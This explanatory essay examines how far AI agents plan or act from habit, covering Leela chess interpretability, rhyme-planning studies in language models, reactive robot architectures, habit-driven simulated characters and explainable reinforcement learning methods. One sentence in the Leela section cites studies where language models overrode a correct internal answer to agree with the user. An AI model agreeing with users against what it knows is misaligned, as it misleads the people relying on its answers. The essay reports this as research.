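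Sandmann and colleagues considered whether the direction just makes captures, checks and sacrifices more likely. Features more closely related to these types of move tended to work better, but the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicted. The result supports a preference for safety as a main cause of the wrong choices, although they have not found exactly how the network implements this preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one.

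### Good advice in most positions

The policy learned to copy the training search's visit counts, but the search did not favour safe moves in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it on each forgotten puzzle, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. Had the puzzles appeared in training, the policy would have learned to prefer the solution.

They probably did not appear, and the network seems to have extended a sensible preference to positions where that preference is wrong. Overall, the final layer helps much more than it hurts. In a tournament between versions of the policy, the version with all the layers was rated 2268, and the one that stopped before the last layer was rated 1670. On puzzles that the full network solves, the second-to-last layer ranks the right move first only 76.7% of the time.

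Adding the external search corrects most of the mistakes. The table shows the share of forgotten puzzles where Leela played the right first move, by the number of positions it could examine.

| Positions examined | Policy from the final layer | Policy from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

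The preference for safety resembles a habit, because it reflects what usually worked in training and persists even where it fails. But value still shaped the preference, because the network learned by copying searches that chose moves by their results.

One action can therefore combine look-ahead with a habit-like preference. Suppose Leela's policy network represents a checkmate in two that starts with a sacrifice, but something else determines its choice and it plays a quiet rook move. An observer who saw only the move might wrongly conclude that the network cannot look ahead, while a researcher who had found its look-ahead mechanism working in this position might expect the sacrifice. Finding a planning mechanism is thus not enough to explain an action. A researcher also has to show that the mechanism determined the choice, for example by removing it and seeing whether the choice changes.

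Other networks may have the same conflict. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models in which a middle layer had the correct answer but later layers replaced it, because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs its whole network once for each token. Many models can write out their reasoning, including an explicit plan, before they answer. A model that answers immediately might still prepare part of its answer internally, and rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for this.

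In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They traced its computation through features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. In one of Anthropic's examples, the first line of a couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends with "rabbit".

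In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, features for "rabbit" and "habit" appear at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. This suggests that the model finds possible rhymes in advance rather than only when it reaches the end of the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead of its usual "like a starving rabbit".

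The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending, with "starving" before "rabbit" and "powerful" before "habit". This is what one would expect if the model had chosen the last word first and written towards it. The choice takes place in one pass, at the line break, but it can influence several later passes because a transformer's attention heads can read the internal activity from earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves.

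If this interpretation is right, the chosen word works a little like one of Bratman's partial plans, because it fixes how the line will end and leaves the words in between open. It is less clear whether the model evaluates possible lines by their results. Two candidate words may be active at once because the model is comparing them, or only because both rhyme with "grab it".

### Replications and failures

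The sound at the end of a couplet's first line already limits the possible rhymes, so information about the coming rhyme at the line break is weak evidence that the model has chosen a word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a probe can read the coming rhyme much better at one place in the network than elsewhere from whether the activity there affects which rhyme the model writes. It calls the place a "causally active planning site" only if replacing that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme makes the model switch to the other rhyme.

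Planning a rhyme also has two parts, which *What's the plan?* (2026) calls forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a suitable rhyme at the end of the first line. In backward planning, it uses this representation to choose words that lead up to the rhyme. The study reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and finds mechanisms similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

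*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the first part in Qwen-3, a family of open models. The researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and steered the model towards a new one. This changed the rhyme in the larger models, which have 8 billion to 14 billion parameters.

To test for backward planning, they compared two versions of the second line, each without its last word. The model had written one while being steered towards the new rhyme and the other without steering. If it had prepared for the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely after the first version. But with steering still applied, the model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either version. The models seemed to hold information about a rhyme without arranging the line to suit it, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku in the example of the rabbit and the habit.

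Another comparison weakly supports the other side. Without steering, the models produced the original rhyme nearly every time after the original line, but only about 60% of the time after the line written under steering. The steered words may have made the original rhyme less suitable, though they did not make the new one more likely.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) poses a larger challenge. It tried to reproduce Lindsey and colleagues' result in open models, using openly available tools for finding features. Across 8,640 lines, changing features at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The change almost always made the next word the one the researchers had chosen, but the effect was gone six words later, too soon to carry a plan to the end of the line. The study concludes that these models choose the rhyme when they write it.

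The failure may be due to the size of the models in the study. Planning may first appear somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Qwen-3 results fit this explanation, since steering changed the rhyme only in the larger models. The evidence of planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters fits it less well.

Alternatively, the models may have had a plan that the tools could not detect or change, perhaps because it was spread over many features. The size of the effects depended heavily on the tool used, and the best intervention strength varied 25-fold. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports that even in the original work, features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems. The results so far make it likely that some language models sometimes choose a rhyme early, but not that they usually do or that they then plan the whole line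 around it.

### Reasoning in writing

None of this limits what a model can plan when it writes out its reasoning. It can list several options, reject one and return to another over thousands of tokens, running the full network for each token. A model that shows no sign of planning a rhyme at the line break might write a better couplet if it first listed some rhyming words. The better couplet would not show that the network could plan the line within a single pass.

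Training can connect the two abilities, though. Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's training with a common way of training models to reason, in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. The tokens in successful solutions are then made more likely, so the network learns to reproduce what this search found, as Leela's policy does. A model might eventually give an answer at once that it previously had to work out in writing, which would be another case of amortised planning.

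Sandmann and colleagues also point out that Leela's search can overcome a bad preference in the policy, because it passes the value of later positions back to the first move, while a model that just samples complete solutions has no such correction. If a preference keeps the model from ever writing the right solution, no attempt earns a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce.

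## What changes when the agent has a body

A Sokoban board or a chess position stays the same while an agent computes its next move, but a robot has to act in rooms where people walk about, using sensors that sometimes miss a wall. In the 1980s, several researchers decided that planning was a poor way to cope with these conditions, so they built agents that didn't plan.

### Robots built in layers

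According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), the dominant robot design in the mid-1980s was "sense-plan-act". The robot's sensors fed a world model, a planner turned the model and a goal into a plan, and a third system carried out the plan. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides the work by behaviour instead. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and a third makes it explore. The bottom layer is a complete control system by itself, and engineers can add the others later without changing it.

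A higher layer can read the data in a lower one and replace some of its messages, which Brooks calls suppression. In the bottom layer, a module called Feelforce treats each object detected by sonar as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. If the total push is large enough, a module called Runaway commands the robot to move in that direction. In the second layer, Wander picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid adds this heading to the push from nearby objects. Avoid's command then replaces Runaway's as the input to the module that turns the robot.

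For example, suppose Wander commands a heading of due north, and a box one unit to the west pushes the robot east with equal strength, both at 1. Runaway would send the robot east, directly away from the box, but Avoid sends it north-east, past the box and roughly where it was going. Runaway keeps producing commands while Avoid suppresses them. The suppression lasts only for a set time, so if Avoid stops sending messages, Runaway's commands get through again and the robot still keeps clear of the box.

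The real robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours. With only the bottom layer running, two people could herd it through doorways. With the third layer, it usually headed for the most distant point it could detect. If a sonar error placed that point behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out and the robot stopped. Another module then detected that it was idle and started searching for a new destination. The robot had not compared any routes, though someone watching might think it had given up on one plan and made another. One of Brooks's starting assumptions is that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment.

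### The world as its own model

Brooks's approach became known for the slogan that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a wall whenever it needs to doesn't have to store the wall's position, so it can't act on an outdated record. This works when the robot can sense what it needs at the time it chooses. An agent at the start of the two-door maze can't see either room, so it can't tell by looking which door is better.

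Sensors also fail. In Gat's example, a smooth wall reflects sonar away from the robot and seems to vanish. A robot that stores its recent readings can infer that the wall is probably still there, while a robot without memory may drive into it.

Brooks's 1986 robot did keep some records. One module produced a map of the obstacles around the robot, and another added up its movements to detect when it had reached its destination. Brooks's list of future layers included building maps and carrying out plans. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that their distinctive feature is the lack of central control.

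Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, makes a similar point by considering what "representation" means. If a signal represents an edge whenever it reliably varies with real edges, then the wires in Brooks's robots carry many representations. Brooks wanted to avoid symbols that a system can combine and reason with. By the looser standard, almost any trained policy has representations, because its activity varies with what it observes. Meeting that standard takes far less than storing routes, as the Sokoban network does.

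Brooks also wrote his robot's rules by hand. His results show that sensible behaviour does not require a plan, but not whether training will produce rules like his or a network that searches.

### Plans as advice

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, accept that people use plans but reject the view that they carry them out mechanically, step by step, like a computer running a program. They argue that no realistic plan could be detailed enough for this, and that events soon make a detailed plan wrong. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may find the kitchen door closed, or may notice a pen on a desk just outside. A mechanical executor would need instructions for both cases, and opportunities like the pen on the desk are especially hard to list in advance.

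In their own view, a plan is more like directions from a friend. They asked three people to walk about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, using one sentence of directions. The sentence named Essex Street, which had no sign at that junction, and left out a detour around a fence. All three found the station. They combined the directions with what they could see and what they already knew about streets, and kept deciding what to do as they went.

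These directions resemble Bratman's partial plans, which also leave the details for later. But Bratman thinks a plan should resist reconsideration, while Agre and Chapman treat it as one resource among several, on a par with the arrangement of someone's equipment or a string tied around a finger.

They also built Pengi, a program that plays the video game Pengo without any plans. The player controls a penguin that kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them, and the cubes slide only in straight lines. In one situation, no cube is in line with the bee. The penguin can kick a cube to the right so that it stops against a second cube, in line with the bee, and then kick it at the bee. A planner would store four steps: go to the cube's left side, kick it, go to its top, kick it. Pengi may take the same four steps without storing any of them. It recognises the arrangement of cubes and goes to the first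 cube. When it later sees a cube next to the penguin and in line with a bee, it kicks that cube, and the earlier kick plays no part in the choice.

Pengi can therefore drop a sequence as soon as the bee wanders off, without having to repair a plan. But its patterns work because Agre and Chapman had already worked out how cubes slide and wired the results into the program. This is close to amortised planning, except that they did the search in their heads instead of leaving it to a training algorithm. Agre and Chapman admit that Pengi regularly does silly things in situations they haven't wired it for.

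Their account of human plans also depends on abilities that Pengi lacks. People following directions know more or less what they are doing and why, so they can tell when an instruction no longer makes sense. In videotapes of people playing cooperative games, a player told to "turn left" might first turn right to kill a monster behind her, and both players would still think she had followed the instruction. A policy that treats "turn left" as a trigger for one movement couldn't make that detour. So the fact that people rarely follow detailed plans doesn't make them much like the lookup table in the maze.

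### Joining reaction and planning

Gat writes that planning took so long that the world could change before the robot acted, and that a single unexpected result could put the robot in the wrong place for every later step. Researchers ended up chasing robots to press the emergency stop.

Robots with Brooks's layers moved quickly and avoided collisions, but they seemed to reach a limit with Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans in offices. Gat found no record of Herbert ever completing a can-retrieval task flawlessly, and as of 1998 no other robot of this design had matched its abilities. He quotes Hartley and Pipitone, two engineers who tried the design and found that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so even a small change at the bottom could require redesigning the whole controller. Sometimes the lower layer should have overridden the higher one. Very similar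 situations could also call for different actions depending on what the robot was doing, and a robot that responds only to the current situation can't distinguish them.

By the early 1990s, at least three groups had independently arrived at much the same solution, with three parts running at once:

- a controller that links sensors directly to motors and stores almost nothing;
- a sequencer that remembers what has happened and chooses which behaviour the controller should run;
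- a deliberator that does slow work such as planning, and may still be computing while the robot switches between several behaviours.

Gat explains the division by what each part has to store. The controller can't be far wrong about the world because it stores so little. The sequencer's records of the past and the deliberator's predictions can become outdated, so these parts deal only with features of the world that the robot can track or predict reliably.

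His example is Alfred, a small robot that entered a contest in 1993. Alfred had a map of a maze but did not know where it was. It found a wall, followed it and recorded each turn, while the deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one position fitted. Alfred then searched for a coffeepot and took the coffee to its destination. It couldn't detect coffeepots, so people had to tell it when it was near one, but it was the only robot to finish the event. It planned by simple exhaustive search, which was enough because the other parts handled everything else.

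If the robot Alfred turned left in a corridor on its way to deliver coffee, "it was following the wall" and "it was taking a planned route" could both be correct explanations. The first describes how the controller produced the turn, and the second explains why Alfred was in that corridor. The turn can't be classified as only reflexive or only planned, but an engineer can find out how much each part contributed by switching off the deliberator and seeing whether Alfred still turns.

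### Skilled action and thought

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related argument about people. Drawing on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, he held that experts mostly act through absorbed coping, responding directly to what a situation calls for without following rules or thinking about what they are doing. His 2007 article *The Return of the Myth of the Mental* discusses Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who began to throw wildly to first base on easy plays but could still make difficult throws that left him no time to think. Dreyfus concluded that thinking about an action can destroy the skill, so thought could not have been guiding it before.

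John McDowell, the philosopher Dreyfus was arguing against, agreed that Knoblauch's attention to his own movements was harmful, but denied that skilled action is therefore free of concepts. His *Response to Dreyfus*, also from 2007, gives the example of someone catching a frisbee. She doesn't think about how to move her arm, but she is carrying out the idea of catching this frisbee, and she knows she is doing so. On his view, reason can guide an action without a separate act of reflection.

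Kirsh makes a similar objection to Brooks, arguing that conceptual thought can be fast. Someone speaking a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, usually without noticing, and the choice depends on what the words mean. Kirsh also points out that one movement can be two different actions. Raising an arm may be a wave goodbye or a stretch, depending partly on what the person means by it.

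Kirsh accepts that much behaviour needs no concepts. He says jigsaw puzzles are hard for perception but easy for the intellect, because the shapes of the pieces can determine every placement. But in his view, a creature has a concept such as "red" only if it can recognise the same property in an apple and in paint, and can consider whether something else might be red too. A person reaching for a red apple without thinking would still meet both conditions, but a policy that heads for red apples in every training level might meet neither.

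Dreyfus's example also fits McDowell's account fairly well. It suggests that watching one's own arm interferes with throwing, but Knoblauch presumably knew throughout that he was trying to get the ball to first base. The dispute gives us no reason to credit a trained policy with such knowledge. If Dreyfus is right, a policy could resemble human skill more closely than its lack of thought suggests, but on McDowell's account the resemblance may extend only to the movements.

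### Acting before a deadline

Experts act fast partly because they face deadlines, which many software agents don't. The Sokoban network can even walk in circles to gain time before pushing a box, but a robot about to hit a moving cart can't delay like this.

Gat measures "fast" and "slow" against how quickly the environment changes. If the world changed slowly enough, or a planner ran quickly enough, the planner could be part of the controller and choose every movement. Whether an agent has to react without planning therefore depends on both the agent and its world. For the same reason, Brooks ran his simulated robot in real time and gave its turns and forward movements errors of up to 5%. He thought a less realistic simulation would lead engineers to the wrong control algorithms.

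Unlike Sokoban, some software environments also change while the agent is deciding what to do. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that AI researchers can study complete agents in real operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper than with robots. The data in a busy database, for example, can change before the agent looking after it has chosen an action. The difference on this point is therefore between environments that change during a decision and those that don't, rather than between robots and software.

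A deadline can also rule out some explanations of an action. If a robot swerves 50 milliseconds after an obstacle appears, and its search program takes a second to run, that program did not produce the swerve. But the deadline can't rule out hidden planning, which would fit within a single run of the network.

### Where the habits came from

People usually form a habit by doing something deliberately many times. For both Owens and Schlosser, this history is part of why a habitual action counts as intelligible or intentional. An agent that learns by trial and error generally starts with more or less random actions, and training may strengthen actions that no one chose. When an agent learns from human demonstrations, the actions were chosen by the demonstrators rather than by the agent.

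*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMS, a September 2026 system that controls simulated people in 3D homes and gives them habits they have never practised. The researchers collected 571 everyday habits from published studies and datasets, and paired each with a cue that triggers it. A language model chooses a set of habits to suit each character's personality and gives each habit a strength between 0 and 1.

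When a situation resembles a cue closely enough, GEMS proposes the matching habit. Meanwhile, a language model suggests actions that would serve the character's current goal, such as preparing dinner. GEMS scores every candidate by

*U* = *w*ᴳ*Q* + (1 − *w*ᴳ)*H*, with *w*ᴳ = ρ(1 − *F*)

and takes the highest. Here *Q* is how well the action's predicted results serve the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *H* is its habit strength, which is zero for an action without a habit behind it. The number ρ is the character's general preference for goal-directed control, and *F* rises with stress, tiredness and mental load.

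Suppose ρ is 0.5, and a character could either start chopping vegetables (*Q* = 0.9, *H* = 0) or check her phone out of habit (*Q* = 0.3, *H* = 0.5). If *F* is zero, chopping scores 0.45 and the phone 0.40, so she chops. If stress raises *F* to 0.2, the weight on goals falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Chopping then scores 0.36 and the phone 0.42, so she checks her phone.

The formula in GEMS follows Miller and colleagues, but the habits it produces are not reflexive actions. Before the character can check her phone, a language model acting as a world model predicts what will happen if she does, and this prediction contributes to the action's score. Each habit therefore gives GEMS another option to evaluate, without saving the effort of thinking about results the way a person's habit does.

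Bao and colleagues tested how human GEMS's behaviour looked to 94 participants. The participants preferred GEMS to records of real human behaviour 43.4% of the time for written descriptions and 46.3% for videos of movement, where 50% would mean that neither looked more human. They also preferred GEMS to a version without habits. These results are useful to anyone designing game characters, but they are weak evidence about how people choose actions, because a writer who understands daily routines well could produce equally convincing behaviour by a different process.

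A comparison with an earlier system, ACTOR, suggests that the habits alone are not enough. When Bao and colleagues gave ACTOR the same habits and let a language model choose among them, its average score for natural, coherent and in-character behaviour rose only from 70.5 to 72.3 out of 100. GEMS scored 88.2, although a language model gave these scores.

### Hunger and stress

An animal's needs change even if its surroundings stay the same. Food is worth less to a rat that has just eaten, and some devaluation experiments rely on this. An animal also keeps learning.

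A policy with fixed parameters has neither property by default, but designers can supply a substitute for changing needs, such as the food, water and energy levels in ForageWorld. A policy that receives these levels as input can learn during training to ignore food when its food level is high, and can then do so without further training or planning.

GEMS represents stress, depletion and mental load as scores from 0 to 10, which a language model updates after each action. Bao and colleagues started some characters with all three scores at 3 and others with one score raised to 7.

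| Do the scores affect control? | Habitual actions, normal start | Habitual actions, one score raised |
|---|---|---|
| No | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Yes | 40.9% | 53.1% |

The result resembles findings that people fall back on habits under stress, but the designers built this effect into the formula for *w*ᴳ. The experiment confirms that the formula works as intended. It doesn't show whether an agent that learned for itself would also rely more on habits under stress, or whether its designers would have to add that tendency.

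The interpretation of a devaluation test also depends on which internal states the policy receives as input. If a trained robot keeps collecting food after its simulated hunger is gone, it may have a strong habit, or its policy may never have received the hunger level.

### What the body does by itself

The nervous system makes some corrections without involving the brain. When a tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, a pathway through the spinal cord makes the muscle contract. Springy muscles and tendons also absorb small bumps before any nerve signal could produce a response. In an extreme case, the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines around 1990 that could walk down a gentle slope using only gravity and their own mechanics, with no motors or computer.

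To explain why the robot Alfred backed away from a wall, one has to know something about its motors. Alfred detected collisions by a rise in motor current, and by then its drive mechanism was already under strain. If it had simply stopped, the motor's control circuit would have held the wheels still and kept the strain in place. Gat therefore made Alfred back up at once. He put this response in the fast controller, although under his own design rules it belonged in the sequencer.

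A complete explanation of an embodied agent's action has to cover its body as well as its policy. Two robots with identical networks may move differently because one has stiffer joints. If a robot recovers smoothly from a push, the network may not have computed the recovery. Researchers can get some idea of how much the body does alone by replacing the network's output with a constant command and pushing the robot again. Software agents mostly avoid this problem, though a game's physics engine can also produce behavior that an observer credits to the player.

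### Fast policies guided by slower models

The comparison between people and machines holds best for robots that combine a fast policy with a slower model. In February 2025, the robotics company Figure announced such a system, Helix, for its humanoid robots. A model with 7 billion parameters processes camera images and a spoken or written request. Seven to nine times a second, it passes an updated list of numbers to a network with 80 million parameters, which sends movement commands 200 times a second. The smaller network issues more than twenty commands between updates, so it can correct a grip while the larger model is still processing an earlier image. In Figure's own demonstration, two robots worked together to put away groceries they had not seen before.

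Helix has a fast part and a slower part, which Figure calls System 1 and System 2, but the slower part does not necessarily plan. It turns what the robot sees and hears into numbers, which might encode anything from a label for the target object to a forecast of the next few movements. It is slower mostly because it is larger. Finding out whether it plans would require the same probes and interventions used on the Sokoban network.

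Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, comes closer to planning in the ordinary sense. A reasoning model works out the steps of a task and passes them in plain language to a second model, which controls the robot. If someone asks for rubbish to go into the correct bins, the first model can look up the local recycling rules and then give instructions for each object. These instructions are an explicit plan, but they don't specify joint movements, so the second model has to interpret them based on what is on the table. Agre and Chapman gave plans a similar role, and their objections to mechanical execution apply less to this system. The second model can also write out some reasoning before it moves, in which case the movement is not reflexive.

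In robots that pair a slower model with a fast policy, the instruction may explain why the hand reached for a bottle, while the fast policy explains how the hand closed around it. An experimenter could separate their effects by moving the bottle just after the slower model sends a message. If the hand follows the bottle before the next message arrives, the fast policy made that correction. If the experimenter instead replaces the bottle with a knife and the hand still closes on it, the policy was probably responding to position or shape, without checking that the object was still the one the instruction named.

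## Methods that explain an agent's actions to people

An agent in the two-door maze goes left, and its owner wants to know why. An engineer could trace the network's internal activity, but most users can't, and the company that sells the agent may not give them access. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning therefore build methods that explain an agent's actions with pictures, statistics or sentences. Different methods can give very different explanations of the same left turn.

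### Recording expected outcomes during training

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. They want to give the same type of explanation for agents that choose actions using stored values, by finding which future states made the agent prefer one action to another.

They first prove that a stored value can't provide this answer by itself. In their example, an agent starts at a junction with two branches, and each branch splits into two endings. The first branch has endings worth 2 and 1, the second has endings worth 1 and 2, and nothing else earns a reward. The best route through either branch is worth 2, so the agent stores a value of 2 for the starting point whichever route it expects to take, and nobody can infer the route from that value.

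Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training could produce explanations of this kind, but their proof covers only what someone can infer from a value. A person who has the stored values for every state and knows how the junctions connect can follow the largest values from the agent's chosen branch to an ending. A trained network may also contain more than values. For example, researchers have read future moves from a Sokoban network's memory without recording anything during training.

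Simulating an agent's actions from its learned values shows where it will go now, but it may have learned those values from different outcomes. If someone swaps the passages in the two-door maze after training, a simulation of the left turn ends in the room worth 4, but the agent still goes left because that door led to the room worth 10 during training.

To preserve this information, Yau and colleagues record expected future states while the agent learns. Their "belief map" *H*(*s*, *a*) holds the discounted number of times the agent can expect to reach each state and take each action there, after taking action *a* in state *s*. Whenever the algorithm updates a value, it updates the map in the same way:

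*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + η(**1** + γ*H*(*s*′, *a*′) − *H*(*s*, *a*))

Here η is the learning rate, **1** stands for one visit to the current state and action, and *a*′ is the action with the largest stored value in the next state. The map closely resembles a successor representation, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

If the map and the value table both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and adding the results always gives exactly the stored value. With a learning rate of 0.1, three trips through the left door raise its stored value to 0.01. By then the map's entry for collecting the reward in the left room is 0.001 expected visits, and multiplying that by the reward of 10 also gives 0.01.

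The main drawback is that the recording has to happen during training, so the method can't help with an already trained agent. The map is also large. With 100 states and 4 actions, the value table has 400 entries and the map has 400² = 160,000. A deep agent needs a second network to learn the map, and the guarantee no longer holds because both networks start from random parameters. Yau and colleagues say the method best suits problems with few states that are easy to draw. For harder problems, they suggest predicting concepts, such as whether a chess piece will be pinned, instead of states.

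They tested the method on blackjack, a pole-balancing task and a taxi game. One blackjack agent, trained on a small, fixed set of past experience, stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it expected to go over 21 more often than a well-trained agent expected to. A simulation of its play would have shown that it stopped early but would not have revealed this expectation.

A belief map doesn't separate aims from side effects, because it includes everything the agent expected to encounter. It describes where the values came from, but Yau and colleagues say they are not trying to explain how the agent computes a value from an observation. If a deep network had learned to search internally, the map would not show it.

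### Estimating intentions from behaviour

In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues propose a method for agents that nobody can inspect or retrain. It uses only observations of what the agent does. The same researchers developed the method further in *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025).

The analyst first chooses a few facts to describe each situation, such as "in the left passage" or "holding a dish". The program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and what follows. These counts make up a policy graph, in which the situations are points and the transitions between them are arrows with probabilities. The analyst proposes a desire, defined as taking a certain action in a certain type of situation. The agent's "intention" in situation *s* is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

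*I*(*s*) = Σ *P*(route), over all routes from *s* that end with the desired action

Suppose an analyst watches 100 trips through a version of the maze where a gate in the left passage sometimes sticks and ends the trip. The agent goes left on 80 trips, and the gate opens on 60 of them. The analyst proposes that the agent desires the prize in the left room, which it picks up whenever it gets there. The agent's intention is then 1 in the room, 60/80 = 0.75 in the passage and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 at the start. If the owner asks why the agent went left, the analyst can answer that going left raised its chance of getting the prize from 0.6 to 0.75.

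The analyst also sets a commitment threshold and ignores any intention below it. Over the 100 trips, the agent is at the start 100 times, in the left passage 80 times, in the left room 60 times, and in the right passage and right room 20 times each. The threshold affects how much of this behaviour the method can explain.

| Threshold | Share of observations with an intention | Average chance of fulfilling it |
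|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 86% |

Raising the threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves the left turn unexplained, because the intention at the start is only 0.6. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the share of observations with an intention as a measure of interpretability. This share reflects how often the method can give an explanation, but not whether people understand it.

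They tested the method on pairs of agents in Overcooked, a game where two cooks make and serve onion soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes. The proposed desires were putting onions in a pot and serving soup. In a cramped kitchen, the graphs showed that one agent mostly cooked while the other mostly served, and that an agent choosing actions at random rarely fulfilled any desire.

In one common situation, an agent stood in front of finished soup holding a dish. Its intention to serve was 0.505, and using the dish on the pot raised this by an expected 0.08. The intention was low because the agent's partner was often near the dishes and might take one too, in which case the agent left the serving to its partner. The method explains the action as a step towards serving if the threshold is 0.5, but gives no explanation if it is 0.51.

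### Where the agent goes and why it learned to go there

Policy graphs avoid the impossibility proof because they don't start from a value. Their counts include the routes that a value leaves out, so an analyst watching the agent in Yau and colleagues' example would see which branch and ending it chose. But if the analyst builds the graph after someone has swapped the maze's passages, the graph attributes to the agent a strong intention to reach the room worth 4, while a belief map from training still leads to the room worth 10. The graph is therefore better for predicting where the agent will end up, and the belief map is better for explaining why it turns left.

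A lookup table, an agent with stored values and an agent that searches would all have the same policy graph if they made the same moves. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that some agents may have no explicit intentions but argue that it is still useful to attribute intentions to them.

It can also be misleading. To an analyst who had watched the first CoinRun agent only on standard levels, it would appear to have a strong intention to collect the coin, yet it kept running to the right when researchers moved the coin. The method can't support conclusions about actions or situations missing from the observations. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that someone with access to the environment could deliberately explore these gaps.

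### The ladder of intentions

Gimenez-Abalos and others have since proposed a "ladder of intentions" to organise the questions people ask about agents. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes it as levels running from the designer's intentions at the top to the executed action at the bottom, with each level causing the one below. A user can ask why the agent chose an action, why it followed a policy that led to that action, and why it put one desire ahead of another.

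In Montese's example, a self-driving car is about to change lanes but brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. A policy graph can already be used to explain that the car had a strong intention to avoid a collision and that stopping served it. Montese wants to add that the car was pursuing two intentions, changing lanes and staying safe, and gave priority to safety. The paper is a three-page summary of doctoral research in progress and reports no user study, so there is no evidence yet that people find such explanations useful.

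Montese identifies a weakness in the earlier method. An intention can be high because the agent consistently works towards an outcome, or just because the outcome is easy to reach. Montese proposes comparing it with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could attain if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. In the maze with the faulty gate, an agent that always went left would get the prize on 75% of trips, so the potential intention at the start is 0.75. The actual intention is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the maximum of 1. The agent's right turns account for 0.15 of that shortfall, and the gate accounts for the other 0.25.

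*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese and others, 2025) also applies policy graphs to real driving scenes. In one scene, the graph gave the vehicle an intention of 0.993 to stay in its lane, which it could do by braking, accelerating or going straight. This forecast was very likely to be correct, but it would not help a passenger predict which of the three the vehicle would do. In a later scene, the graph produced a plan for changing lanes, but the vehicle braked instead.

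If the car's policy is a network with fixed parameters, the upper levels of the ladder mostly describe its design and training. The method would construct the explanation that the car "prioritised safety" from how often the car took each action. The network might represent two aims and compare them, or it might have learned to brake whenever something large appears in front of it.

### Maps of important pixels

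A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small region, run the network again and record how much its scores for the actions change. For the left turn in the maze, the map might show a bright patch over the left door. An agent that turned left to reach what was behind the door could produce this patch, but so could one that only recognised the starting position by the door's colour.

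In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined how researchers had used saliency maps to describe game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

To show how claims based on saliency maps can be tested, Atrey and colleagues trained agents on two Atari games and then changed the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents often seem to dig a tunnel through it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming there. When they moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the brightness around the tunnel changed considerably, so it had depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. The agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general, though it might still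 aim at them in some places.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, for example by holding it constant or repeatedly setting it to random numbers. The maps hardly changed, but the agent earned different amounts of reward under each alteration, usually because it died early. The agent evidently used the score, but the maps could not show how. It may have learned a lookup table linking scores to actions, which is possible because Amidar plays out the same way every time.

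Enemies in Amidar also seemed brighter on the saliency maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. But measurements showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them.

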